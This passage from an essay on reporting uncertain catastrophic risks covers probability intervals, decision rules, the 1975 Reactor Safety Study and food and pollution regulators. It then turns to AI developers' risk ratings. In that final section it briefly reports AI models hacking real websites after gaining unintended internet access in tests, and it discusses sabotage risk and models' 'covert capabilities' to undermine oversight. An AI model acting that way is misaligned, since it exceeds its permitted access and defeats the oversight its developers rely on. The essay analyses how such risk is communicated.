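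The two discussion groups, with 13 people in all, were more informative. One member ignored the zero because the agency "wouldn't have reported it if there was zero risk". Another was annoyed that EPA couldn't "even figure out if there is a risk or not". A third suggested leaving the zero off the graph. Someone also proposed saying whether there was a risk before giving the interval, which is close to the two-part statement recommended earlier for hazards that may not exist.

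In the later surveys, respondents again doubted a lower bound of zero, with comments such as "it's probably not zero". Half of the Oregon respondents agreed that the government makes announcements about environmental issues only when the risk is high. Anyone who believes this has good reason to discount the zero, because the announcement is itself evidence of a higher risk. A report that a company has to publish every year is not evidence of this kind, so a zero there might reassure people more.

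There is no good evidence that including zero in a range calms most readers, and there are some signs that it makes them doubt the assessor. The evidence on both points comes mainly from young, well-educated Oregonians who read about pollution in the 1990s. Readers who would rather not worry are probably an exception. One discussion-group member predicted that they would find "plenty of support for not worrying about it" in such a range, and Dieckmann's results on worldviews make that easy to believe.

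## How regulators use an interval, and what should be reported with it

Suppose an official is told that the probability of a fire at a fuel depot over the next ten years is between 0 and 2 per cent. The fire would cost $1 billion, and a $5 million barrier between the tanks would remove the whole risk. For an official who goes by expected loss, the barrier is worth buying if the probability is above 0.5 per cent ($5 million ÷ $1 billion). That figure is inside the range, so the decision depends on which probability the official uses.

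| How the official picks a probability | Probability | Expected loss without the barrier | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0% | $0 | No |
| Average, with weight even on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 2% | 0.2% | $2 million | No |
| One-fifth of the weight on the upper end, the rest on the lower | 0.4% | $4 million | No |
| Average, with weight even from 0 to 2% | 1% | $10 million | Yes |
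| Half the weight on each end | 1% | $10 million | Yes |
| Upper end | 2% | $20 million | Yes |

Both averages are consistent with "0 to 2 per cent", but they lead to opposite decisions. On the logarithmic scale, the decision also depends on the lower limit of the range over which the weight is spread. Raising that limit from one in a million to 1 in 1,000 increases the average to 0.63 per cent, which makes the barrier worth buying.

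A range that starts at zero can show that a safeguard is not worth buying, but it cannot show that one is. If the barrier cost $25 million, the break-even probability would be 2.5 per cent, and nobody who accepted the range and went by expected loss would buy it. However little the barrier cost, the range would still include zero, and at that probability the money would be wasted.

### Rules for acting on a range

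The standard rule is to minimise expected loss, which requires a point estimate. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) quotes the philosopher John Broome, who tells climate policymakers to keep to this rule and "do your best with probabilities and values". The main objection, raised by defenders of sets of probabilities, is that the evidence may not supply the weights. Invented weights can determine the decision, and policymakers may reasonably refuse to stake a great deal on guesses. But an official who refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to build the barrier. An official who leaves it unbuilt acts as if the probability were below 0.5 per cent.

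The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a more cautious rule in 1989. For each option, the official finds the largest expected loss over the set of probabilities, then chooses the option for which that loss is smallest. Buying the barrier costs $5 million whatever the probability, while going without it has an expected loss of up to $20 million, so the official buys it. This rule is much less cautious than planning as if the fire were certain, which would justify paying almost $1 billion.

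Bradley and colleagues call the worst-case rule "arguably too cautious" because it ignores the rest of the range. Suppose the official must choose between two depot designs at the same price. The first has a risk somewhere between 0 and 2 per cent, and the second has a risk of exactly 1.9 per cent. The rule favours the second, although the first is safer across 95 per cent of its range. The rule also gives whoever sets the upper end, possibly one alarmed expert, a lot of power over the decision.

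A compromise is to take a weighted average of the best and worst expected losses, an idea usually credited to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. For the depot, the official should buy the barrier if the upper end gets more than a quarter of the weight. The weight expresses how cautious or pessimistic the official is, and no evidence about fires can determine it, so two officials with the same report could choose differently without either making a mistake. The rule also ignores everything between the two ends, so it gives the same answer whether most of the probability lies near 0 or near 2 per cent. Its advantage is that an official can publish the weight and others can object to it.

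### Wider ranges for higher stakes

Multiplying every cost and loss by 100,000 doesn't change the advice that any of the three rules gives. Hill thinks this is a mistake. In an example from Bradley and colleagues, someone who boards a bus without a ticket runs a small, uncertain risk of a fine, and a town that allows a nuclear plant nearby runs a small, uncertain risk of a catastrophe. Even if the odds are the same and the benefits increase in proportion to the losses, it seems reasonable to be more careful about the plant.

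Hill proposes using several nested ranges, with narrow ones for low-stakes decisions and wide ones for high-stakes decisions. The narrowest range contains the assessor's best estimates, and the assessor has more confidence in each wider one. Suppose an assessor's best estimates run from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and the assessor has high confidence only in 0 to 2 per cent. A shopkeeper deciding whether to spend $5 to prevent a $1,000 loss can use the narrow range. The expected loss is then at most $3, so the shopkeeper does not spend the $5. The depot's official uses the wide range, applies the worst-case rule and buys the barrier, although the odds and the ratio of cost to loss are the same.

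Hill's proposal needs only a ranking of confidence, such as low, medium and high. Several rival models require a numerical weight for each probability, and someone who can't settle on one probability is unlikely to find it easier to settle on a set of weights. But Hill doesn't specify how to measure the stakes, how much confidence each level of stakes demands, or which rule to apply to the chosen range. This gap is serious for catastrophes, because the stakes are about as high as they get and the official therefore has to use the widest range. Combining that range with the worst-case rule brings back the extreme caution that the proposal was meant to moderate.

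Assessors would also have to publish more than one range for the same outcome, which they rarely do. In its fifth report, the IPCC assessed how far the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It had high confidence that the figure was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and medium confidence that warming above 6 °C was "very unlikely" (at most 10 per cent). Since "likely" allows up to a 34 per cent chance of an outcome outside the range, a planner who insists on high confidence has to allow for up to a 34 per cent chance of warming above 6 °C. People with the most at stake need a high-confidence limit on the chance of this outcome, but these findings give none below 34 per cent.

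Philosophers disagree about whether the IPCC could use a system like this. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel could not coherently apply a related model from the same team, and that the model might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that this criticism rests on misunderstandings. The dispute concerns a panel with hundreds of authors, but a single team assessing one risk could publish both a narrow and a wide range without much difficulty.

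### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely. No commercial reactor of the usual American type had melted down, so there were no accidents to count. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years calculating the risk instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, released the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

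Rasmussen's team started from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and followed what would happen as each safety system worked or failed. To find the chance that a system would fail, they worked backwards to the pumps, valves and human errors that could disable it. For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence melts the core once in 100,000 years. They added up the sequences and got a chance of a core melt of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

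The reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent a year. The calculated risk was 300 times lower, so experience alone could not have supported it.

In the executive summary, the team compared reactors with other dangers. It put the yearly chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million, the same as for a meteorite. In notes under the graphs, the team wrote that the nuclear probabilities could be five times higher or lower, which gives a range of 1 in 5 million to 1 in 200,000 for this estimate. The table that included the meteorite gave only the single figure.

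After heavy criticism, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. But they were "certain that the error bands are understated", though they couldn't say by how much.

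They could be sure the range was too narrow without knowing the right one, because they had found flaws in how it was calculated. The team had too little data for many components, used some poor statistical methods, and did not carry the uncertainty consistently through the calculation. It had also struggled with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. If 1 per cent of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fire, both fail about once in 90,000 times, or 11 times as often. An analyst who doesn't know the shared percentage therefore can't estimate the chance of both pumps failing to within a factor of ten.

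Other errors pushed the estimate up. The team had made some cautious assumptions out of regulatory habit, and could not give operators credit for improvising during an accident. Lewis and colleagues could not weigh these errors against those that pushed the estimate down. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty. Reviewers more favourable to the study's conclusions also found that it had done so. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the study's average risk was too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

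Lewis and colleagues criticised the executive summary most. They said it was by far the part of the study most widely read by the public and policymakers, and that it did not emphasise the uncertainties enough. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short account by the agency's historian, they also objected to its "soothing tones".

The NRC accepted the criticism in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress that January. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff who used the overall results to compare nuclear power with other dangers had to indicate how uncertain the results were and note how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far too low for experience to confirm. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would also get the Lewis report.

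NRC staff could still use the study to compare the risks of different accident sequences or designs, since an error that affects both sides of a comparison may largely cancel out. The new policy had "a chilling effect on the staff", as a later NRC director recalled, but it did not last. Two months after the policy, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

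The accident also provides weak evidence about the overall figure. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied a 2 per cent chance of at least one core melt, and a risk five times higher implied about 10 per cent. The evidence is weaker still because only part of the core melted. The wider error bands that Lewis wanted would have made the accident less surprising.

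### Upper limits for chemicals and averages for reactors

Regulators often reduce a range to one figure, and the figure they choose depends on the field. For chemicals that may cause cancer, the EPA has traditionally used the "plausible upper limit" described earlier. This works well for deciding which chemicals to ignore. If an agency acts on lifetime risks above 1 in 100,000 and a chemical's upper limit is 1 in 1,000,000, the agency doesn't need to know the exact risk. But if the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, the agency has learned only that the chemical might be dangerous.

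Upper limits can also be more extreme than they look. Suppose a risk depends on how much of a chemical people swallow, how much of it the body absorbs and how potent the chemical is. The assessor is 95 per cent sure that each value is at most ten times its median. Multiplying the three upper limits gives a risk 1,000 times the median, but all three values are unlikely to be so high at once. If they are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent limit for the risk is only about 54 times the median. The multiplied figure is a limit of about 99.8 per cent, and a reader who takes it for a 95 per cent limit will overestimate how worried the assessor is.

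Ranking hazards by their upper limits can direct money to the less harmful one. A new solvent might have a risk that averages one in a million but could be as high as 1 in 10,000, while an old pesticide has a risk firmly established at 1 in 20,000. The solvent has the higher upper limit, but if equal numbers of people were exposed, the pesticide would kill 50 times as many on average.

The NRC told its staff to compare the mean estimate of risk with its reactor safety goals, which avoids piling up cautious assumptions. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the final policy of 1986 aimed to keep a neighbour's risk of being killed soon after a reactor accident below 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. That limit would be about 1 in 1.6 million a year, using the 1975 study's figure of 1 in 1,600 for accidental deaths.

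The mean still depends on the width of the range. Suppose an assessor's median for core damage is 1 in 20,000 a year, and the 90 per cent range extends a factor of five in each direction. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1 in 12,400, which meets the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 that the NRC found useful in 1990. If the assessor's actual uncertainty extends a factor of 30 in each direction, the mean is about 1 in 2,400 for the same median, roughly four times the benchmark. Understating the range can therefore make a reactor appear to meet the benchmark when it does not, even if an official looks only at the mean.

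The NRC's safety advisers complained in March 1986 that they saw no "appropriate guidance for including uncertainties in decision making". The final policy only partly answered this complaint. Staff were to understand the main uncertainties, support the numbers with other engineering arguments, and keep several layers of protection in case the numbers were wrong, but the policy included no formula for weighing a wide range against a narrow one. In 1990 the commissioners concluded that the uncertainties were still too large for the numerical goals to serve as licensing requirements.

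The advisers had suggested a more explicit approach in 1980, with two thresholds for each kind of risk. For every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, they proposed a goal of fewer than two delayed cancer deaths and a limit of ten. An estimate of 3 to 8 would miss the goal but stay within the limit, while an estimate of 1 to 15 would mean that the assessors didn't yet know enough to tell whether the risk met the goal or the limit. An official who compares a single mean with a single threshold can't see this difference.

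Calculated risks now matter more in reactor licensing. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes Part 53, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026 as a voluntary route for approving new commercial reactors. Risk assessment is central to safety classification and emergency planning under the new rule, and applicants propose their own measures of risk. For designs with little operating experience, the applicants' error bands will probably deserve at least as much scrutiny as their averages.

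### Guidance from EFSA and the Institute of Medicine

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has more detailed instructions for reporting a range. When assessors have a full distribution, EFSA tells communicators to give a mean or median, then one or two ranges with their probabilities. In one example, experts estimated that 16 out of 100 dairy cows slaughtered in Europe in 2015 were pregnant. They were 50 per cent certain that the true average was between 9 and 27, and 98 per cent certain that it was between 2 and 60. Readers can see without a graph that the true average could be much further above the estimate than below it. Giving two ranges also suits Hill's proposal, since people can use the wider one when they have more at stake.

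Communicators should describe the shape of the distribution if readers need it to understand the message, as they nearly always do for rare disasters. If there is a legal limit or another value of special interest, EFSA also recommends giving the probability of exceeding it. For the depot, that value is the break-even point of 0.5 per cent. Someone who spreads probability evenly from 0 to 2 per cent gives a 75 per cent chance that the frequency is higher. If they instead spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to 2 per cent, the chance is 14 per cent.

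Another example comes closer to a statement about catastrophe because its range describes a frequency. Experts estimated how often a British toddler's intake of the pesticide carbendazim from apples would exceed the safe level in a day. They put it at 10 times in 10,000, and were 95 per cent certain that it was between 1 and 40. In a longer version for better-informed readers, EFSA adds that the calculation covered only five sources of uncertainty, and that the experts judged the others separately. The short version should include that caveat too, because without it readers will think the 95 per cent covers every way the experts could be wrong.

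When the assessors can't reach a conclusion, EFSA's communicators have to say so and avoid any wording that hints at one. They should also explain briefly what is missing, such as data on how a toxin affects cattle. This is better than reporting a range of 0 to 100 per cent, which looks like a finding.

EPA asked for similar advice in the US. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) recommends putting bounds on the uncertainty and describing how it might affect the decision. The committee behind it found that EPA sometimes carried out many uncertainty analyses but often left them in appendixes, and did not always include the ranges in its summaries. Lewis had found a similar fault with the reactor study 35 years earlier.

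One of the EPA tables that the committee reproduced shows why a report should explain how uncertainty affects the decision. EPA estimated that a revised limit on fine-particle pollution would prevent 5,000 non-fatal heart attacks in 2020 (95 per cent interval 2,500 to 7,500), and that a stricter limit would prevent 8,700 (4,300 to 13,000). Both intervals run from about half the estimate to one and a half times it, presumably because the main uncertainty is how strongly the particles affect the heart, which is the same under either limit. If the effect is weak, both limits prevent fewer heart attacks but the stricter one still prevents more, so the overlap between the intervals is not a reason to doubt its advantage. The uncertainty does affect whether the extra benefit justifies the extra cost.

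### What should accompany an interval

An interval should be reported with its coverage, especially if it starts at zero, because any probability outside it then lies above the upper end. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the depot's fire risk is between 0 and 2 per cent. If the risk averages 10 per cent across the remaining tenth of the assessor's probability, that tenth adds one percentage point to the overall probability of a fire, which is enough to justify the barrier even if the risk inside the interval is negligible.

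The interval also needs a central value, and the assessor should say whether this is the mean or the median. If the weight in the depot's interval is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the mean is 0.2 per cent but the median is only 0.014 per cent, and an official who goes by expected loss needs the mean. The median mainly helps to indicate the shape of the distribution, which the assessor can also describe in a sentence: "We are 70 per cent sure that the frequency is below 0.1 per cent, but there is a 7 per cent chance that it is above 1 per cent."

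Readers should know whose uncertainty the interval describes, because an official can average one team's judgement but needs further assumptions to average a spread of expert estimates or a limit from a test. The assessors should also state which uncertainties they left out. The reactor study's error bands might have caused less trouble if the team had said they covered only the uncertainties it knew how to calculate.

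Knowing why an interval is wide helps an official judge whether waiting for more research would help. If the depot's interval is wide because nobody has tested whether heat spreads between the tanks, a test could narrow it. If it is wide because fires depend on how future managers will behave, further study may not narrow it much.

Assessors can estimate how much a narrower range would be worth. Suppose a test could reveal the exact frequency before the official had to decide, and waiting cost nothing. If the weight is spread evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, the official would buy the barrier for $5 million without the test. With the test, the official would still buy it three times in four, and would otherwise accept an average expected loss of $2.5 million. The expected cost falls to about $4.4 million, so the test is worth up to $0.6 million. If the weight is spread evenly on the logarithmic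 scale instead, the official would go without the barrier if there were no test, and the test is worth about $0.8 million. People who disagree about whether to build the barrier could therefore agree to pay $300,000 for the test.

Finally, the assessor should explain which end of the interval the decision depends on. For the depot it is the upper end, because lowering it from 2 to 0.4 per cent would rule out the barrier on expected loss, whereas raising the lower end from 0 to 0.4 per cent would leave the decision open. Scientists who think costs are not their business can still report the chance that the frequency exceeds 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent, and leave the official to work out the break-even point.

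All this belongs next to the interval, since few readers will look for it in an appendix.

### One statement rewritten

Statements like "Experts put the risk of a major fire at the depot at 0 to 2 per cent, which is low but not negligible" are common. This one doesn't define a major fire or give a time span, and readers can't tell whether the range represents one judgement or several. An official could use it to justify either decision about the barrier.

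Suppose the assessors actually spread their weight evenly on the logarithmic scale. They could write this for the regulator:

> We estimate a 0.2 per cent chance of a fire causing about $1 billion of damage at the depot in the next ten years, if equipment and staffing stay as they are. This is the mean of our team's joint judgement, based on engineering models rather than a record of similar fires. The median is 0.014 per cent. We are 90 per cent sure that the underlying frequency is below 0.75 per cent, and we treat 2 per cent as the highest credible value. The range is wide mainly because nobody has tested whether heat from one burning tank would ignite the next. A $300,000 test should settle this. The proposed $5 million barrier is worth its cost if the frequency is above 0.5 per cent, and we think there is a 14 per cent chance that it is. On our mean estimate the barrier is not worth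 buying, but a regulator who gives the 2 per cent figure more than a quarter of the weight would require it. We advise running the test before deciding.

The public version can leave out the median and the weights. It should probably use counts as well as percentages. The Institute of Medicine cites an experiment in which 24 physicians had to combine several probabilities about a cancer screening test. Only one worked out the answer from percentages, but 16 did so from counts such as 30 in 10,000. Counts have a drawback, in that people who are bad with numbers tend to see a risk as higher when they read it in that form, so it is safer to print both:

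> There is about a 1 in 500 chance (0.2 per cent) of a fire causing around $1 billion of damage at the depot in the next ten years. Among 10,000 depots like this one, we would expect about 20 such fires. This is our best judgement, but the real number could be less than one or as high as 200. We are unsure mainly because nobody has tested whether a fire in one tank would spread to the next. We plan to run that test before deciding whether to build a $5 million barrier, and we will publish the result. If it shows the risk is above 1 in 200, the barrier will be worth its cost.

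## How AI developers report catastrophic risk

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI model, in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which covers its abilities and dangers, reports a score of 161.98 on an index of AI capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 158.20 to 169.00. It describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment roughly means a model acting against ethics, the law or its developer's intentions.

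The contrast is a little unfair, because Anthropic got its interval by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the tests, and nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to recalculate from. But Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count either, and it still published a figure and error bands that critics could challenge.

### Four ratings without a scale

In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first company-wide risk assessment under its current safety policy. The report's summary rates four kinds of risk.

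| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage an organisation that relies on them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and development in key fields | Very low |
| People with limited resources use AI to get known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use AI to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

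Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these words where it presents them. In two footnotes on sabotage, it gives a 50 per cent proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large increase. That doesn't help a reader interpret "very low", because it doesn't state the starting risk. A 50 per cent increase could take a risk from 0.01 to 0.015 per cent, or from 10 to 15 per cent, and the second adds a thousand times as much risk.

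The table also gives no time span. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second risk could be much larger, but each row has only one rating.

The fourth rating is the most informative, because it separates the likelihood ("low") from the assessors' uncertainty ("substantial uncertainty"). The difference between the ratings for sabotage ("very low but not negligible") and automated research ("very low") is harder to interpret. A reader might conclude that the risk from automated research is negligible, which Anthropic doesn't say.

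Below the table, Anthropic summarizes all four risks as "low". In February, then, "low" apparently included "very low", much as the IPCC's "unlikely" includes "very unlikely". By August, Anthropic was treating "low" and "very low" as separate levels, and news outlets reported its move from one to the other.

### Ten months of "very low"

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". It kept using "very low" as it built more capable models, sometimes adding that the risk had risen. The phrase appears in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

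| Date | Models | Rating of sabotage or misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Early June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| Late June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
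| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |

The April rating shows which way the risk moved but not by how much. It could mean a rise from 0.01 to 0.011 per cent, or from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. The Torino scale had the same weakness with asteroid 2024 YR4, but NASA also published the probability of impact as a percentage.

The difference between "low" and "very low" also seems to have been easy to overlook. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally described misalignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after publication. A company could make the same mistake with a number.

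METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and wrote that it agreed the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "low", although Anthropic had written "very low". METR may have been using the terms loosely, but under the later usage this would count as a disagreement.

### The change in August 2026

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in tests of its models' hacking abilities. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a review of past tests found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access, and that in three of them the model hacked real websites.

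Anthropic explained in September that it had raised its models' risk rating to reflect "increased uncertainty", although its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". The rating changed because Anthropic had become less certain, and it might still have used the old word to describe the size of the risk.

Anthropic could believe its arguments and still be right to raise the rating. More doubt about a reassuring argument usually means a higher overall probability of catastrophe, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders.

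Readers can't tell this change from an ordinary increase in danger. The figures below are invented, with the uncertainty assumed to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| | Median | 90 per cent interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.01% | 0.002% to 0.05% | 0.016% |
| August, if the risk itself looks ten times higher | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.16% |
| August, if only the uncertainty has grown | 0.01% | 0.0002% to 0.5% | 0.16% |

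The two versions of the August estimate have the same mean and upper end, so "low" might be a fair label for both, but they call for different responses. In the first, the assessor is 95 per cent sure that the risk is above 0.02 per cent, so the company probably needs better safeguards. In the second, the median hasn't moved, and finding out what went wrong in the tests might bring the estimate back to February's level or show that the risk is far higher. An interval with a median would have shown readers which had happened. An interval alone would have been less clear, because the lower end is easy to overlook.

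Anthropic could have stated the level of risk separately from its uncertainty, even without numbers. In February it had called one risk "low" with "substantial uncertainty", and it could have followed the same pattern by writing "very low, but with much more uncertainty than in February".

News reports mostly presented the change as an increase in risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* mentioned the recent incidents but described the risks as "not as low as the last time". That is a fair reading of the rating, and an expected one, since readers normally assume that a word used for both likelihood and uncertainty is about likelihood.

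A change from "very low" to "low" can correct an earlier rating rather than report an increase in risk. Anthropic made such a correction in the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, according to thezvi, when it revised a February rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a likely reason in its title and reports that the filters were off for eleven months.

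In the other case, automated research, Anthropic wrote in September that it "continue[d]" to assess the risk as low, though the February table had rated it "very low". The rating may have changed in between, or Anthropic may have been using "low" in the broad sense again. If Anthropic had given a figure, such as 0.01 or 0.1 per cent, readers could tell which.

### Factors that readers can't multiply

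The August report also contains something closer to a calculation. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. It divides this into several kinds of misalignment, and breaks the risk from each kind into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sensibly separates the chance that severe misalignment exists from the chance that it leads to catastrophe, much as Rasmussen's team did with reactor failures, but its contents pages state the main claims in words. The report calls severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive (present across a wide range of situations) "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report says, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

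Readers have to supply their own numbers to multiply these factors. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10 per cent. "Somewhat likely" isn't on any of the four official scales compared earlier, but 60 per cent seems a reasonable guess, which would leave 40 per cent of the harm unmitigated. The product of the first and last factors is then up to 4 per cent. Anthropic surely means something smaller. If it means 1 in 10,000 by "very unlikely", the same two phrases give 0.004 per cent, a thousandth of that figure.

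Even that calculation depends on a loose reading of "likely to be mitigated". The formula uses the share of harm that remains, but the phrase seems to describe the chance that mitigation succeeds. The two are equivalent if mitigation either works completely or fails completely, but not if it usually works in part.

Anthropic rates the expected harm from some kinds of misalignment as "low". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so the rating is hard to interpret unless readers know what the harm is low compared with. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths. Some people would call that low because the chance is tiny, while others would not call 1,000 deaths low.

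Without the numbers behind them, labels for separate risks don't show whether the combined risk is "low" or "very low". Suppose "very low" meant below 0.1 per cent. Four separate risks of 0.05 per cent would each be very low, but together they would come to about 0.2 per cent, which is above the threshold. Multiplying has the opposite effect, since three factors that are each "low" at 5 per cent give a product of 0.0125 per cent, which is very low.

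Thezvi found an apparent contradiction in what Anthropic says about misalignment risk. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low", but one of its claims is that the risk from misalignment somebody has deliberately put into a model is "low". If that risk is part of the total, then the total is at least "low", and Anthropic's arguments can't have supported "very low" overall. This objection works if "low" means the same thing throughout. Anthropic might reply that "very low" was its conclusion about accidental misalignment, or that "low" in the claim's title was meant to include "very low". Either reply would be plausible, but numerical estimates would make both unnecessary.

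The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose, and it accepts that several other claims would fail if this one did. It is the reactor study's problem of common-cause failure again. Say that, if the claim is true, the chance of severe misalignment is 1 per cent and a tenth of the harm goes unprevented. The product is 0.1 per cent. Now allow a 5 per cent chance that the claim is false, in which case the figures are 20 per cent and four-fifths, with a product of 16 per cent. The combined figure is then:

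(0.95 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 16) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

A modest doubt about one premise makes the answer nine times as large. These numbers are also made up, but Anthropic's staff could put their own into the same formula to see which premise mattered most, which they can't do with the words "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

### METR's review of the evidence

METR also reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic rated as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

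METR agreed with the rating but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Another criticism was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation. AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating all of it, and that could also be dangerous.

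METR sent Anthropic these comments, then wrote a second version to cover the changes it expected the company to make. That version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The IPCC uses confidence ratings to distinguish the quality of evidence from likelihood. METR in effect rated the likelihood "very low" and the quality of the evidence poor, but readers of Anthropic's table saw only the likelihood rating. Most of them were also less able than METR to judge the evidence, because Anthropic had shown METR material that it did not publish.

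METR and Anthropic agree on the words "very low", but as with Sherman Kent's board, that doesn't show they agree on the odds. METR might mean 1 in 1,000 and Anthropic 1 in a million. The ambiguity may not have mattered much for a model that plainly couldn't do the work, but it will matter more as models get closer to doing it.

In August, Anthropic separately reported being "less confident" in its assessment of the unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios. This explains why the uncertainty grew, which readers could not learn from the rating.

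### Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rates catastrophic risk, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is more specific than "catastrophic". A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels" for various dangers, with lower alert thresholds for early warning.

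OpenAI uses "High" to describe what a model could do in the wrong hands or without safeguards, while Anthropic uses "low" to describe how likely a catastrophe is once safeguards are in place. A model can therefore be at OpenAI's High level and still pose a very low risk. Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, some of them numerical. For example, it thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent on one of its internal tests.

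When a developer's rules tie a statement of possibility to an action, the developer can act without estimating the probability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had a rule for that case, so nobody needed to know whether the chance was 5 or 50 per cent. Anthropic does something similar when it treats a model as able to help with known biological weapons without being sure that the model has reached that threshold.

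Such rules make sense as long as the burden of the precautions is small compared with the harm. They don't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic calls the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible", so readers must again guess the probability.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, in which a large group of independent experts reviews the evidence for governments, covers AI in general rather than one company's models. It mainly describes what the evidence shows and where experts disagree, including about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Because it describes this disagreement in words rather than numbers, readers learn that the question is unsettled, but not whether the experts' estimates differ by a factor of two or of ten thousand.

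### What AI laws and codes ask for

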